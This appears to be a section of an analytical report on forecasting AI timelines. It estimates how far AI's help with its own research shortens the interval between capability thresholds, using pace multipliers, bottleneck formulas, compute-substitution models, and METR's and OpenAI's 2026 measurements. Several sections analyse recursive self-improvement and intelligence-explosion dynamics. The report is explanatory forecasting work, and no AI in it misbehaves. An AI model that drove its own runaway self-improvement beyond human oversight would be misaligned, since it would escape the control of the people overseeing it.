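In November, the same group found evidence that its newer forecasts had been too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from a METR assessment that AI had sped up overall progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7 figure is uncertain, so it doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, but such an early surprise suggests that their ranges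 were too narrow.

These misses are large compared with the worked example's allowance for speed, a factor of 1.5 either way at 80% confidence. Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is an error of just over 1.5. Cotra's January median implied 2.3 doublings in a year, but by METR's figures AI made three in the roughly nine months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Astra, about 1.7 times as fast. We can't estimate the typical error from a few forecasts that are discussed partly because they missed. But errors of this size happen in both directions, so shifting every forecast the same way would not fix them.

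A cautious forecaster could allow for a factor of two either way in the doubling time. The median in the worked example stays at 16 months, but the 80% range widens from 8–34 months to about 6–41 months, and the distance now accounts for less than half of the variance. The chance that the interval is under a year rises only from 30% to 34%, while the chance that it is under six months roughly doubles, from about 4% to 9%.

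## How automated AI research shortens an interval

Forecasters might badly misjudge the speed of progress, in part because AI has started to speed up its own development. AI agents take over research tasks such as writing code and watching experiments, so researchers get through more work each month. They sooner find algorithms that get the same ability from less computing power. The next model then crosses the next threshold earlier and helps with the research for its successor.

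A company whose programmers work five times as fast does not reach the next threshold five times as soon, because each step between faster programming and reaching it passes on only part of the gain from the step before.

### Uplift and the pace multiplier

Whereas uplift concerns people's output, the pace multiplier measures how many times faster overall AI progress runs than at some baseline rate. Two estimates from 2026 are both 1.7 but measure these different things. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made all AI R&D labour 1.7 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues inferred a pace multiplier of 1.7 for Anthropic in November, which they call a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

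On Cotra's assumptions, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so multiplying labour by 1.7 multiplies that pace by 1.3. If Anthropic's example is typical, about half of overall progress in a normal year comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power for training. Researchers' extra productivity speeds up only the algorithmic half, so overall progress runs at roughly (1.3 + 1) / 2, or 1.15 times the old pace.

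A pace multiplier of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes 5.8 times the labour. In the running example, the window is 22 months at the long-run rate. The labour uplift would shorten it to 19 months, and the pace multiplier of 1.7 would shorten it to 13.

Some published multipliers measure only how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines its multiplier as the number of weeks of research without any AI released after 2024 that would equal one week with such AI, assuming no significant increase in computing power. With a multiplier of five, overall progress in a normal year, when computing power also grows, is only about three times as fast.

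### The bottleneck formula

The square root is one way to allow for the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. A simpler way is to divide the work into a share *f* that AI speeds up *k* times and a remainder that takes as long as before:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project takes ten months, six of them spent on work that AI can do five times as fast. Those six months shrink to 1.2 and the other four stay the same, so the project takes 5.2 months. With *f* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.9.

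Faster AI would add little to the total speed-up, because the four months of work that AI doesn't do would remain. At 100 times the speed, the total speed-up would be only 2.5. Widening the range of tasks that AI can do helps much more. If AI did 90% of the work at only five times the speed, the total speed-up would be 3.6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a large loss of this kind. They imagine a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. They guess that it would speed up coding about 100 times but algorithmic progress only about five times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. For the formula to give a fivefold gain, coding would have to take up 81% of the original time.

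The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If writing code took almost no time, they would probably choose projects that needed more code and less of everything else. The formula also leaves out the quality of research decisions. An AI that chose experiments better would reduce the number needed, which could save more time than writing the code faster.

Some of the work that AI speeds up may not have been delaying research. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, one team's experiments in a typical lab run while another team is coding. A team that finishes its code early may just wait longer for the chips.

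### The running example with a multiplier

A constant multiplier is easy to apply. Dividing the 21.8 months at the long-run rate by 1.7 gives 12.8.

If AI keeps getting better at research, the multiplier will rise during the window. Suppose it starts at *s* and grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that after a time *t* it is s × e^(gt). *B* is the length of the window at the baseline rate. The window closes when the progress made so far adds up to *B*:

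∫₀^t s × e^(gu) du = (s/g)(e^(gt) − 1) = B

Solving for *t* gives:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gB/s)

If the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.693 a year. With *B* at 1.82 years, the interval is 0.80 years, or 9.6 months, and the multiplier reaches 3.0 by the end of it.

The table also includes a longer window that ends at three working years, Kokotajlo's old estimate of the horizon needed for Automated Coder. For simplicity, both windows use 50% horizons.

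| Pace multiplier | 16 to 167 hours | 16 hours to three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 22 months | 55 months |
| 1.7 throughout | 13 months | 32 months |
| Starts at 1.7, doubles every year | 9.6 months | 18 months |
| Starts at 1.7, doubles every six months | 7.9 months | 13 months |

The growth of the multiplier matters less than its starting value in the short window, but it matters a great deal in the long window. A forecaster has little evidence for choosing *g*.

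Large multipliers can shorten an interval from years to months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, unless the superhuman coder already qualified as one. They put the multiplier at 5 at the start and 25 at the end. If it grows exponentially between those values, four years of work takes 0.32 years, or about four months, close to the 0.3 years in their simulation. The result is only as reliable as the four-year estimate and the two multipliers, and they say their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

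### Counting the speed-up twice

These calculations start from the long-run rate because AI did little AI research for most of the period since 2019. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months may already reflect some of AI's help, so applying the same multiplier to it without checking how much could count that help twice. At that rate the window is 12 months, and dividing it by 1.7 gives seven months, which is right only if AI's help with research did not contribute to the models behind the figure.

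The safer rule is to divide the window by the ratio of the future multiplier to the average multiplier over the measurement period. If the average was 1.3 (an invented figure) and the multiplier stays at 1.7 from now on, the ratio is 1.31 and the window lasts just over nine months. If the average was already 1.7, no correction is needed.

Something other than AI's help, probably reinforcement learning, must have caused most of the early part of the recent speed-up. Dividing the long-run doubling time by 1.7 does give 3.8 months, almost exactly METR's figure. But METR measured an even shorter doubling time in January 2026, for models released since 2024, and Lifland and colleagues consider a multiplier of only 1.2 for May 2026, four months later. AI's help may since have replaced the earlier boost or added to it, and the two possibilities imply different windows.

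Lifland and colleagues avoid double counting in their simplest forecast by extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line and adding no further acceleration from automation.

### When the speed-up sustains itself

A multiplier can rise because companies keep adding staff and computing power, which lets them train better AI. It can also rise because AI improves fast enough to keep accelerating its own development, even if staff and computing power stop growing. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this second case "foom", in which a given percentage improvement in AI software causes a larger percentage improvement in the research that follows. It calls the alternative "fizzle", in which the resulting improvement is smaller than the one that caused it.

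Tom Davidson, who studies this question at the research group Forethought, has helped develop models that reduce it to a ratio, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. (Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power.) If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

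- If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last and progress keeps accelerating.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and progress slows down.

The difficulty of finding new ideas is already part of *r*. The ratio is low if researchers soon run out of easy improvements.

Even with *r* above 1, AI cannot improve until someone has built and deployed the next version. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that capabilities can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each cycle of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which is all that a short interval requires.

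Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop is strong enough today, without assuming that AI does all the research. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, or growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
2. The increase in capability from better algorithms. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
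3. The increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

The loop breaks even if the third quantity is about 15% per ECI point, because gaining 4.5 points then roughly doubles research effort, which doubles algorithmic efficiency again. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift after the company's models had gained 16 ECI points, or about 9% per point. That is below break-even, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the loop does not seem to have been self-sustaining over that period.

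The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain that covers all of training. With a tenfold gain, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the break-even point would fall to about 7% per ECI point. The loop would then be just strong enough at 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and raise the break-even point again.

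The 9% is also an average since February 2025, but a forecast depends on how much the next point adds. Lifland and colleagues argue that each recent point must have added more than the one before. Two of the economists behind the model wrote in METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Any acceleration may also be temporary or narrow. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part eventually limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so research can at most double its speed.

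They also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from broader ones. AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms while improving at the usual pace in areas where answers are hard to check. A forecaster should therefore be more willing to apply a large multiplier to a threshold in coding or hacking than to one in laboratory biology.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

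The most common objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips, so extra AI researchers couldn't test most of their ideas. Davidson sets out this objection and the replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a parameter, ρ. With computing power fixed and equal weight on labour and computing, multiplying research labour by *L* changes the speed of algorithmic progress by:

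speed = (½ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −1, this is the bottleneck formula with *f* equal to one half. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes the square-root rule from the conversion above. Any negative ρ caps speed, however much labour a company adds.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

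Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI has used an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing to argue that an acceleration would soon fade.

Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because the estimates come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. A sixfold speed-up is already about the ceiling for manufacturing, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

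Davidson also argues that the number of experiments isn't fixed, because more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't let a company run more of those. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

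This answer is weaker than it looks because AI companies' workforces grew very quickly during the later part of that decade, which could have hidden a growing shortage of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale, at 2.5x a year compared with 1.5x for small models. If the best improvements show up only in large models, researchers will miss many of them in small experiments.

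Direct evidence from AI companies hasn't settled the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well labour and computing power replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their two models gave different results. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that allowing for limited computing power cuts the effective return to research by about a factor of three, to below the break-even point. That calculation uses a ρ of 0, so acceleration can fizzle out even without a hard ceiling if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output.

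Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training computing power in under a year without more hardware. The dispute matters much less for an interval that starts now, because ten times the labour gives a speed-up of between 2.4 and 3.2 for any ρ from −0.4 to 0. The estimates differ widely only once AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much labour as today's researchers.

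### Naam's case against an explosion

Two months before comparing test results with internal company data, Naam made a broader case against runaway progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises four reasons for doubting an explosion:

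- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money.
- AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

Naam's chart of the loop uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the loop seems too weak by a factor of less than two. The gap depends largely on how much AI helps researchers. By their method, a loop five to ten times too weak means AI raised research output only 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 ECI points, instead of fourfold. That is plausible for an average over 2025 and early 2026, given how much people exaggerate in surveys. So small an increase is harder to reconcile with a pace multiplier of 1.7, which would require algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast.

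The second and third reasons are sound, but they describe diminishing returns, which the model already includes, so they can't weaken the loop further. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns, with each unit of progress requiring more research spending than the last, but that progress had still accelerated.

Later evidence has weakened the fourth reason the most, though it still fits the steady rise of the top public ECI score before Astra's release. In November, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Smith points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on unpublished data.

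In the essay that Smith quotes, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, uses mathematics to argue the opposite. He says that AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years wherever a computer could check its answers, and that AI research can be checked in the same way. The comparison works well for tasks like making code run faster. It is less convincing for new training methods, because checking a proof takes little time or computing power, while checking whether a method works in a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips.

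In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts part of the sceptics' case, saying that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result. Naam, for his part, still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

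## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2025 and 2026

Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration depends partly on how much AI already helps its developers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to measure this by timing programmers with and without AI, surveying staff, counting code and experiments, and comparing how fast one company's models were improving with their earlier rate. Only the last method measures the pace of progress. Forecasters can estimate the pace from some of the others if they make a few assumptions, but the rest show only how much work people are giving to AI.

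### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers that randomised which of their tasks they could use AI for. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes how one participant lost time by not noticing when the AI had finished and by repeatedly cleaning up the same small breaches of the project's coding conventions. Better settings would have prevented much of both problems.

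The slowdown METR measured is now out of date, because the models were from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some of the developers had little practice with AI. But what the developers believed differed from what METR measured by 40 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust any estimate based on self-reports.

The 1.04x to 1.2x range for how much AI speeds up developers comes from METR's second trial, which covered late 2025 and was reported in February 2026 (METR, 2026). METR considers the range too low because of who agreed to take part. According to Kwa, developers' preference for using AI has since become so strong that a trial can no longer measure their uplift. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because developers still have to do some of the tasks without it.

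Taken at face value, an uplift of 1.2x would barely shorten the interval between thresholds. Under the earlier square-root conversion, it would raise the overall pace by about 5%. In the running example, the time to progress from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks would fall from 22 months at the long-run rate to 21. The 1.2x figure also applies to open-source developers, who have older models and less computing power than the staff of AI companies.

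### What technical workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The answers differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. For example, AI might save a researcher days of work on an interactive dashboard that may barely benefit the project.

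The value figure is the one needed to forecast AI progress, and even that may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The average coding uplift they reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to spring 2026. But METR points out that two of Anthropic's earlier surveys had fewer than 20 respondents, while the one published with Claude Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. Some of the rise may therefore be due to differences in who responded.

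In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considers a literal 4x productivity gain very unlikely. For the gain to be that large, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, in each hour.

Surveys are most useful for estimating growth, since a constant exaggeration would partly cancel out, but their growth rates also differ. If we subtract one from each uplift, as in the earlier coding-uplift calculation, Anthropic's figures rise from 0.25 to 3, which is one doubling every two months. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, which is one doubling every seven months by the same calculation. Going from 4x to the 20x that Kokotajlo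 associates with Automated Coder would take about five months at Anthropic's rate and about 18 at METR's.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12x from internal models by November 2026. Compared with the spring figure, that is one doubling every four months, but the two figures probably aren't directly comparable because the later one comes from informal reports.

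### What more code implies

Measuring code output avoids relying on people's opinions. According to Kwa, code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their other work hasn't sped up, the uplift under a standard economic model is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, about 2.5x, because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

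Part of the eightfold increase in code could also come from AI making code longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of about 1.8x to 2.1x. AI also makes it easy to write code of little value. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

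The table shows these estimates converted into intervals with the same square-root rule as before. The conversion assumes that each uplift applies to all research work, which extends the results of the trial, and of any survey that asked mainly about coding, beyond the work they covered.

| Evidence | Labour uplift | Overall pace | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1x | 1x | 22 months |
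| Developer trial, late 2025 | 1.04x–1.2x | 1.01x–1.05x | 21–22 months |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4x–2x | 1.1x–1.2x | 18–20 months |
| Anthropic's code output | 2.5x | 1.3x | 17 months |
| Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | 4x | 1.5x | 15 months |
| Anthropic's staff, November 2026 | 12x | 2.2x | 10 months |

The uplifts differ more than tenfold, but the longest interval is only a little over twice the shortest. The conversion does not account for faster research using up easy ideas sooner, so the last two intervals in particular are probably too short for the uplifts given.

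### OpenAI's data on research activity

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent running. The ratio had been below one until June, so it more than tripled in under three months.

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, not how much they produced, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the result as more than three days of research output for each human day. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or finish in one hour what would take a person eight. Nobody can convert the 3.1 figure into an uplift, let alone an interval between capability thresholds, without knowing how much an average agent-hour contributes.

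Spending has the same limitation. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen reported daily bills of up to $23,000. These sums suggest OpenAI considers the agents worth having, but a company could spend this much whether AI made research 10% faster or three times as fast.

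OpenAI also found that researchers were contributing code faster and that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the data began in January 2025. AI's help may explain only part of the increase in experiments, because OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably. More experiments should lead to faster progress, but the count could rise without any extra progress if each experiment were smaller or less well chosen.

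Some less formal evidence is more persuasive about where AI helps. Teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay for researchers who need technical help.

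OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace. This also applies to these measures, because the tasks AI can't do take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

In November, OpenAI published a longer list of measures, including the cost of AI use relative to human labour, researchers' own views, lines of code, numbers of experiments and a capability index for its models. The index is the best of these for estimating an interval because it tracks what OpenAI's models can do rather than the amount of activity.

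### Choosing experiments

If computing power limits research, AI could help more by choosing better experiments than by coding faster. Suppose an AI's choice of experiments let a company learn twice as much from each chip (an invented figure), as if it had twice as many chips for research. If computing power and labour matter equally, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, which would shorten the running example's window from 22 months to 18.

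Companies would have to let AI make these choices first. In August, high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, and people set the research priorities. Plans are much shorter than programs, so this fraction may understate AI's influence, but it is not evidence that agents were directing the research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made the most direct attempt to measure the pace of progress inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training, staffing, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that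 the team did not have full access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

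Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

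Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's argument that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. If so, some of Anthropic's doubling came from adopting methods that had already sped up OpenAI.

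METR listed further reasons it could be wrong. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated, which made differences between recent models harder to measure. Finally, the index covers well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how performance on these relates to what the models can do in the world.

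For an interval that starts now, the cause of the speed-up doesn't matter as long as the new pace continues. A gap on the index that would have taken Anthropic 12 months at the earlier rate would take six at twice that rate. With METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, it would take between four and about nine months.

### Redactions and independence

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public, and it withheld most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

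That is a plausible reason, since a precise account of what sped up Anthropic's research would help its competitors. But outsiders can examine only part of the evidence for the twofold estimate and very little of the evidence about its cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's private view was closer to METR's than its public report suggested. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

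METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

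### From a doubling to a 1.7x multiplier

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training computing was not one of them.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Two simple calculations give about the same number. The first starts from the measured pace, 1.9 times the historical one, and attributes 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. The second assumes that the effects of the different causes multiply, so AI's part of a doubling is 2^0.8 = 1.74.

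Because METR's estimate is uncertain, so is the AI-caused multiplier. If AI accounts for 80% of the excess over 1x, an overall pace of 1.3x implies an AI-caused multiplier of 1.24x, and 3x implies 2.6x. The higher values would have surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the 80% is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for it reduces AI's share to less than half.

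Tadepalli uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling both labour and experimental computing triples progress, while tripling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.8, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. As a rough estimate, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which implies an AI-caused multiplier of about 1.4.

The argument depends on Anthropic having increased its experimental computing in proportion to AI's help. That would have been sensible, but this doesn't show that Anthropic did it. Whether it did matters more for later intervals than for the next one, because a better model can immediately add research labour on the chips a company already has, while extra computing for experiments requires more chips or diverting them from other uses.

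A forecaster also has to apply the multiplier to the right starting rate. The 13-month window comes from applying a multiplier of 1.7 to the average pace since 2019, but METR's comparison starts in March 2024, when time horizons were already growing faster than that average. Based on METR's January data for models released since 2024, the window was 10 months. If the growth of time horizons had since sped up as much as Anthropic's index, the window would now be about five months, but it is 12 months based on METR's November data.

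The two measurements could both be right, because the time-horizon trend follows the best models from any company and METR made its tasks harder in November. But time horizons don't confirm the doubling, so for now it is safer to apply the doubling to gaps on Anthropic's index than to gaps in task length.

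## What lengthens an interval

AI's help with research is only one influence on progress, and several others could slow it. A slowdown lengthens an interval only if it delays the upper threshold more than the lower one. In the running example, a six-week halt to all progress before AI reached 16-hour tasks would have delayed both thresholds by six weeks and left the 12-month interval unchanged. The same halt after that point would lengthen the interval to more than 13 months.

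### Slower growth in computing power

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons grew exponentially, and so did the computing power that AI companies used for research and training. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that growth in computing power drove the growth in horizons. In their model, it does so in two ways. A company can use extra chips to train larger models, and it can use them to run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If computing power grows more slowly, both kinds of progress slow down in proportion:

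future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If computing power grew at half its past rate, the doubling time would rise from METR's latest figure of 3.6 months to 7.2, and the running example's window would last 24 months instead of 12.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, the models differ mainly in how much computing power went into training them. Training with ten times the computing power multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8 in both families, as the model requires. The gains were slightly smaller for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

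One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one week two years later than on the old trend, and one month four years later, in 2033 instead of 2029. The interval between the two therefore grows by about two years, from 14 months to just over three years. At 80% success, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend, because AI is further from it when growth slows.

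AI progress is already ahead of these dates. According to METR's November figures, AI could do tasks about a working week long by September 2026, whereas the old seven-month doubling time would have put that at around 2028. The running example's window should close in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A longer window would be more exposed to the slowdown. Going from 16 hours to three working years takes 31 months at METR's latest rate, counting from April 2026. If, hypothetically, the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, it would take 41 months.

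The slowdown may come later than those projections suggest. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote in August 2026 that companies seemed likely to invest more in AI than had seemed likely the previous December.

The proportional rule is also less certain than it was in 2025. Horizons now double about twice as fast as they did then. If part of that acceleration came from something other than computing power, slower growth in computing power might not slow the growth of horizons by the same proportion.

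Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration. In a version of their model that also counts human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%, so human labour makes little difference. AI labour could make a much larger difference if the optimists in the debate over compute bottlenecks are right.

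### Limits to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could stop adding to the pace of progress even if total computing power kept growing at the same rate. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used so little of their computing power.

Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses one (the figures are invented). Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase, to 100 units, raises the total by 82%. A third, to 1,000 units, would multiply the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

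This reasoning was behind the early-2026 prediction that horizon growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. So far it hasn't. Horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November, and Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as in a period that already included much of the boost from reinforcement learning.

Gains from reinforcement learning may have started to fade without slowing overall progress, because faster gains from pretraining or from AI's help with research could have made up the difference. The overall pace is therefore poor evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

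The prediction also has another year to run. If the doubling time returned to seven months from December 2026, AI would take about eight more months to reach 167-hour tasks, instead of four. The window would then last about 16 months, only about a third longer, because AI has already covered more than half the distance.

### Training time

A better training algorithm doesn't improve existing models, so a company has to train a new model with it before that model can help find the next improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that a typical training run takes about three months.

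Training time can become the main delay when research speeds up. Suppose researchers need nine months to improve the algorithms and then three to train the next model, for a cycle of 12 months. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the cycle would still take 3.9 months, so progress would be only about three times as fast. A company could use more efficient algorithms to shorten the training run, but it would give up some of the gain in ability.

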